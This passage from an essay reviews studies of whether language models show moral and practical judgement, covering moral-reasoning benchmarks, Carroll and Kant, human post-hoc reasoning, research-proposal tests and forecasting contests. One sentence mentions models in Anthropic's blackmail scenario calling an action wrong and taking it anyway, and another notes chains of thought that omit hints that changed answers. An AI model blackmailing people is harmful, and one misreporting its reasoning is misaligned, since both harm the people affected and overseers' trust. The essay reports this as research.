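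*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in six models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models and people without training in philosophy identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without labels showing which came from a model.

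On 12 cases from published research, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and several did better. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. On this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win an estimated 53% or so of comparisons with a human answer on the published cases and about 41% on the new ones. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

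This fits Zhu and Lazar's results better than it first appears. A model may list the considerations that a case description points to, yet overlook one that the description mentions only in passing. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can write good criteria and still fail in messier settings. Lazar worked on both studies.

The gap of 12 percentage points is moderate and hard to interpret. Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best human answer for each case, not a typical one. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated the first set of results. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the raters did not prefer their answers to those of untrained people. Either philosophers have no advantage on everyday cases or the raters, who were not philosophers, couldn't recognize it. If they couldn't, their ratings of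 the models are also less informative.

All six models are now old, and the experiment didn't compare the same model with and without a chain of thought. o1, which always reasons before answering, did not differ significantly from people on the new cases, but neither did GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, which don't. A chain of thought could help by going through a story detail by detail, or it could commit the model early to the wrong detail, as faulty first steps did in mathematics.

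### Justifications that don't match choices

If the considerations a model states determine its choice, the choice should be consistent with them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife because he can't afford to buy it.

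They classified the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest about abstract principles such as human rights. About half of adults reason mostly at stage 4, which centers on rules and social order, and about 20% at stages 5 and 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

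Some models also gave a high-stage justification for a choice that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. It was largest in mid-sized models such as gpt-oss-120b and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3. The researchers conclude that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance, which they call moral ventriloquism.

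Kohlberg's stages are a poor basis for that conclusion. They describe how a person justifies a choice, not which choice the person makes. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison (a low stage) or out of respect for a principle of property that everyone could accept (a high one). An action therefore has no stage of its own, and a high-stage argument for a supposedly low-stage action need not be inconsistent. A clearer case of inconsistency would be a model that argues for stealing the drug and then recommends against it, or one that calls an action wrong and takes it anyway, as several models did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

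The comparison with people also assumes that a model with real moral understanding would pass through the stages as it grew larger. It need not, because a model reads about both rules and abstract principles in training, while a child meets rules first. Kasat and colleagues treat each model's staying at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas as a sign of rigidity. But a person who consistently argued from principle would also stay at nearly the same stage, and could still give a different answer to each dilemma.

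Kasat and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. Kohlberg's theory is contested, and its top stages resemble what developers reward in training, which may make the argument circular. Language models also classified the responses, and they may rate responses too highly for mentioning rights and dignity. The finding that models talk like Kohlberg's most advanced reasoners is well supported, but showing that the models lack moral competence would take other evidence.

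### Choices that form a cycle

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined only models' choices, not their justifications. If a model weighs how wrong different acts are, its choices should be transitive. When it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C.

Three of the acts in their test were a staff member loudly interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. Suppose a model judges the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption. Let w stand for how wrong each act is:

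w(interruption) > w(insult) > w(remark) > w(interruption)

GPT-5.2's choices among these three acts formed a cycle, whichever act in each pair came first. Together they imply that the interruption is worse than itself, so no set of scores for how wrong each act is can fit all three. Each judgement might sound reasonable, and the model could defend each with a good argument, but it can't have made all three by comparing how wrong the acts are.

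Wasson and colleagues paired seven kinds of violation, including cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, in all 21 possible ways. They presented the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They measured each model's preferences by the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as its first token. A single ranking fitted the preferences in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 did the model also favor the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time in every pair. The researchers then tested whether the model might be switching at random between several consistent rankings, which fitted 13 sets.

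A 60% success rate on the first test is far above chance. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose one act from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, form a consistent ranking.

Presentation order is a bigger problem for the models. Swapping the two acts in each pair changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical cruelty as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. The order has no moral relevance, so this resembles the case of the model that chose Maya because of her place in the list. People show order effects in moral choices too, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effects are larger in models.

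When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. They regard this as an artifact of averaging and state that, for three of the models, the average ranking matches none of the individual sets. That isn't quite right for GPT-5.2, whose average ranking matches the one it gave at the fourth level of severity, in both orders. GPT-5.2 was also the most consistent model, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

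The test does not directly measure how chains of thought affect moral choices. All five models ran without thinking because the method requires the probability of the first output token, so each choice came from one forward pass. A model that first wrote down how serious each act was might choose more consistently, or it might write a new justification for each pair and remain just as inconsistent. Wasson and colleagues leave this question open.

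### The same dilemma in different words

A competent model should respond to morally relevant changes and ignore the others, like the model that gives the apple to whichever child has missed breakfast. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models for both abilities by having them act as agents in three dilemmas. In one, the agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had earlier declined an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of stakes.

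The models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, how often the model acted either stayed about the same or moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. This is what we would expect if the harm to the customer affected the model's choice, and imitation of moral language alone doesn't easily explain it.

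But the wording mattered too. For eight of the nine models, rephrasing a dilemma while keeping the facts and numbers the same changed the rate by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. The largest change was 99 points, also for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Madur found almost no such effect. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine cases out of ten, with thinking off or on. Madur drew many scenarios from well-known philosophical examples, for which models may have learned a settled answer, whereas Libert and colleagues wrote new dilemmas in which both options are defensible. A small change in wording can change the choice of a model that is nearly undecided, which is less worrying than a reversal in a clear case. Earlier models were sensitive to even smaller changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that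 answers changed when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Libert and colleagues also added information that settled each dilemma, so that everyone involved wanted the same thing. In a dilemma about a financial company's data policy, the legal team reported errors in the internal documents, and the customer said that reading the policy online would be better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had consistently favored openness, and in some runs its answer still required giving the customer the details from those documents. Openness with customers is a good principle, but the model applied it here when the reasons for it no longer held.

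## Human judgement: what the comparison claims

Applying a good principle where the reasons for it no longer hold, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, is what people usually call poor judgement. Judgement is the ability to tell, in a particular case, what matters, which rule applies and whether to trust or act on a conclusion. The argument that a chain of thought can't supply it runs roughly as follows:

1. A chain of thought is a series of steps.
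2. Adding further steps does not settle whether a step is sound, relevant or permissible.
3. People settle this by judgement.
4. Models have nothing that does this work.

So step-by-step reasoning does not give a model human-like judgement.

That conclusion may mean only that judgement doesn't come from the written steps, which would also be true of a person's notes. Or it may mean that a model that reasons in steps has no judgement at all. The second, stronger claim holds only if nothing else in the model could produce judgement, and most of the disagreement is about whether anything else could.

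### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" in 1895. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
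- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must also accept Z. Achilles proposes another statement, C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too and has Achilles write it in a notebook, then asks why A, B and C together oblige him to accept Z. Achilles has to add D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have passed the thousandth step, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

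Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that a premise is different from a rule of inference. A reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and writing down another sentence can't replace doing so. The same is true of a chain of thought. If a model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and then writes that this step is correct, the second statement is just more text, and something still has to determine whether it is true and what follows from it.

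That something need not be judgement, however. A program that checks proofs can get from A and B to Z without C as a further premise, because its designers built the inference into it. Carroll's dialogue shows that reasoning requires something besides text, but it doesn't show what that is.

### Rules for applying rules

Immanuel Kant had made a related point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that rules alone can never settle whether a rule covers a particular case, because each new rule must also be applied. Under the cafeteria's $500 approval limit, for example, someone has to decide whether two $300 orders to one supplier count as one purchase. A further rule could say that orders placed on the same day count together, but then someone has to decide whether an order sent at midnight belongs to that day.

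Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practice but can't acquire through instruction. A doctor, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because they lack this talent or haven't had enough practice with real cases. Kant thought the great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgement.

This makes Kant awkward for critics of language models to cite. The regress is a serious problem for the older kind of AI program, in which engineers wrote down the rules. But a neural network learns mostly from examples, which is closer to the practice Kant recommended.

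The regress also applies to people. A manager who decides that the two orders are really one purchase may give a reason, and perhaps a reason for that reason, but eventually has to recognize them as one purchase without a further reason. If the regress showed that nothing following rules could have judgement, it would also rule out judgement in anyone who reasons in words. It shows a difference between a text and whoever or whatever uses it, but it doesn't show one between people and models.

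Further steps can still help a great deal. In Tsui's experiment, adding the word "Wait" led models to recover from many planted errors that they had otherwise left uncorrected. A new step can state a fact the model had neglected, but this helps only if the model then uses that fact. When a question was missing a number, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote that it might not be solvable, but usually answered it anyway.

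### People who decide first and explain later

Psychologists have found that people often decide first and explain the decision afterwards. The claim that people use judgement to accept or reject a reasoning step suggests instead that they examine the step and decide based on whether they find it good or bad.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, virtually all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outside observer would.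 Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition was similar, in that it described the method taught in schools.

The shoppers may have been less mistaken than they seem. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that people probably looked at the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far. If they kept the newer pair whenever it seemed no worse, they were choosing by quality, and position affected only the order of the comparisons. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued more broadly that people report their thoughts much more reliably while they are solving a problem than when someone asks for an explanation afterward. A chain of thought also comes before the answer, so it is more like thinking aloud than like the shoppers' explanations. It can still be unreliable, since models often leave out a hint that changed their answer.

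Jonathan Haidt extended the idea to ethics in "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001). In a story he described, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many people said this was wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of a child with a genetic illness. When an interviewer pointed this out, they often still said it was wrong but admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend those judgements, as a lawyer defends a client.

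Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) found a simpler explanation for many of these answers, which is that people hadn't believed that the siblings would be unharmed. If so, harm was a real reason for their verdict. Reasoning can also change a verdict. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument that such an act could be acceptable. When people had to wait two minutes before answering, the strong argument persuaded them more than the weak one, but when they answered immediately, the argument's strength made little difference. Haidt had allowed for private reflection of this kind but thought it was rare.

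Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that people reason one-sidedly because reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and to evaluate what others say. On this view, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own opinions, but more demanding when they assess someone else's. In an experiment that Mercier published with Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues in 2016, people solved logic problems and gave their reasons. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

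This is very close to the blind spot that Tsui measured in ordinary language models. People and models both judge others' reasoning more harshly than their own, though the causes may differ.

None of this shows that people lack judgement. An experienced nurse who sees that a patient is getting worse, and only later works out why, may be judging very well. But it does mean that people's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of how they judge, so it is unfair to compare models with someone who always decides for the reasons they give.

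### Reasoning length and human thinking time

Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning resembles people's in at least one measurable way. A 2025 study by researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of a reasoning model's chains of thought with the time people took on the same problems. In four kinds of reasoning task, problems that took people longer also led to longer chains. The same pattern appeared when comparing one kind of task with another.

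The length of a model's reasoning might match human times only because the model writes more whenever a problem looks complicated. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, examined this possibility by testing two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. The match with human times did not vary with the effort setting, which suggests that it depends on how much more the model writes for a hard problem than for an easy one, not on how much it writes overall.

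Two systems can need similar amounts of work for a problem without solving it in the same way. A program that multiplies numbers digit by digit takes longer with longer numbers, as a person does, but nobody would credit it with judgement. One of the MIT researchers, quoted by the McGovern Institute, noted that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation is probably not in language.

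The study also measured how much effort problems take, but judgement includes deciding whether a problem is worth that effort. R1 kept generating reasoning about questions with a missing number long after doubt first appeared in its output, when most people would have stopped.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives the fullest defense of the claim that models lack human judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgement, which is careful thought that has to fit the world and that the thinker takes responsibility for. A reckoning system processes representations, while a person with judgement also knows that the representations are about something and gives them up when the world turns out to be different.

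Suppose a stock list shows 40 liters of milk but the refrigerator is empty. A reckoning system may keep planning around the 40 liters, or replace the number when someone enters a new one. A cook with judgement knows the difference between the entry and the milk itself, and cares whether the children have any to drink. Smith takes the idea of caring from another philosopher, John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn".

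Smith wrote before reasoning models existed, but he did consider neural networks. He thought they handled a world that doesn't come divided into neat categories better than rule-based programs did, but were still reckoning. He did not claim that a machine could never have judgement.

Other critics emphasize the body. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people recognize what matters in a situation because their bodies, needs and skills involve them in it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also describe human perception, memory and action as organized from an embodied, emotional standpoint. They warn against inferring a human-like mind from human-like performance, and recommend assessing understanding, reasoning and moral competence separately, with evidence for each.

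Accountability is a third candidate. A manager who approves a bad purchase can be asked to explain it, and may lose their job. A model can write an apology, but it has no job to lose, and the people who built or used it bear the responsibility.

These views can support two claims. The first is that judgement by definition includes caring or being accountable, so a model without those qualities lacks judgement however good its decisions are. The second is that a system without concern, a body or accountability will decide badly, and this can be tested. The second claim matters more to someone choosing whether to rely on a model, but the first still matters for deciding who should be responsible.

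### Weighing without written rules

The main reply to Smith's side is that the network may already have some judgement, so the text need not supply it. In each forward pass, the network combines a very large number of signals from the text, and training has determined how much each one counts. Nobody wrote a rule for this, and the model's output doesn't have to include one. If people can recognize a case without following a rule at every step, it is hard to see why a network could not do so in principle.

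There is some evidence that networks do. In the tests by Libert and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade much less often when it would cost the customer more. Phan and colleagues found that models often gave the right answer after their chain of thought had reached a wrong one, so the networks did not simply follow the text.

But a network that weighs many signals at once can still weigh them as poorly as a bad rule would, and its weighting is harder to inspect than a rule. The models that Wasson and colleagues tested in a single forward pass often changed their ranking of wrongs when the order of the options changed.

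The reply also changes what step-by-step reasoning might contribute. Training a model on chains of thought adjusts the same network that does the weighing, so it could improve the model's judgement even if no single step contains any. It could also make that judgement worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Experiments are needed to show which happens, and two kinds of task from 2026 have produced very different results.

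### Choosing between research proposals

Deciding which research project deserves months of work is a good test of judgement, because there is no formula for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four researchers read each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion.

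Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only narrowly better than chance. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (Sarah Wang, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

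Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5's 12-point gain is modest evidence that more reasoning helps.

One of the models' errors resembles a failure of judgement that Kant described, in which someone knows a rule but doesn't apply it. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications relied on this criterion 42% of the time. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which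 implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt, some models' judgement improved and others' did not. The models often used shortcuts in their justifications, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

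The human result is less impressive than 77% suggests. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal (17%), but more came from different expectations about what would work (23%) or different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21%). The researchers also spent only about six minutes on each proposal alone and four discussing it. The test shows that models don't share the preferences these researchers were most confident about, but it can't show whose preferences would lead to better research.

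*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models' ideas with research that people later published. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as human research in 2026, but rarely used the same concrete approaches. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that these were not better ideas that people had missed. The models' proposals trailed the papers most on their chance of success. So the models were reasonably good at predicting where a field was going, but much worse at choosing what to do within it. Similarly, in the moral tests, models listed considerations well but weighed them less convincingly.

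The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra in everyday use. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very intelligent but very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's reading of mostly negative user feedback, not a measurement.

### Forecasting

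Forecasting also seems to need judgement. To estimate the chance that a company will go public by March, a forecaster has to decide, without a predetermined rule, which past cases are comparable, how much weight to give a rumor and when to ignore the latest headline.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

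| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

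Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring cup. In September, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

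Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company argues that a system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecast about the US Federal Reserve when there was no real signal from the bank, and turned out to be right. It also objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its remark that Metaculus's professionals lead by a large margin no longer fits the 2026 results. But its objection about short-term questions is a good one, because success on events a few months away is little evidence about the quality of forecasts for the next twenty years, which nobody has been able to score yet.

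Within that limit, the results are strong evidence that models have something that functions as judgement, unless judgement by definition requires concern or accountability. They don't show that the chain of thought is responsible, because most of these systems are ordinary frontier models inside a program that takes them through a long research process, with tools, advice and sometimes additional agents (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

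### Learning from being wrong

Forecasts differ from research proposals in that the world eventually scores them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability p and its real chance is q. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

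The expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. If the real chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. Training with this penalty encourages a model to be exactly as confident as the evidence warrants, whereas the usual reward for correct answers encourages it to guess. Developers can calculate the penalty automatically for any event that happened after the model's training data ended. The contest results don't show how the best bots learned, and their makers may have used past results to improve the surrounding program instead of the model.

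Most of the proposals in TASTE have no such score. Baig and colleagues chose the task partly because progress on many questions in AI safety can't be checked with verifiable rewards, for example in research on the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet.

The two tests differ in other ways, any of which could explain part of the gap. Bots can search for news and combine many forecasts, while the models in TASTE saw only the text of the proposals. Bots are also scored on whether they are right, even if every expert disagrees with them, while the models in TASTE were scored only on whether they agreed with people.

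An experiment that changes the feedback but keeps the kind of task is therefore more informative. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed models pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better when researchers tested them. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even when it could look up related papers. The team then trained GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, on about 6,000 pairs with known results. With the same ability to look up papers, it chose correctly 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing that human experts also judged, it scored 64.4% and the experts 48.9%. Training on known outcomes gave GPT-4.1 a fair amount of the judgement that o3 lacked despite its long chain of thought.

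The same condition seems to apply to people. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that such intuition is reliable only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert gets enough feedback to learn them. Chess players and firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters usually don't. This may also be why the safety researchers agreed so little before they talked.

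The outcome of a moral decision rarely shows whether it was right. If a cafeteria manager gives Maya the whole apple, no later event proves the choice correct. But the other children may complain, a parent may call, and the manager may have to defend the decision and reconsider it the next time food is short. Being accountable to others provides a kind of feedback that outcomes don't. A language model's network does not change during a conversation, so it learns from a complaint only if its developer collects it and uses it in training.
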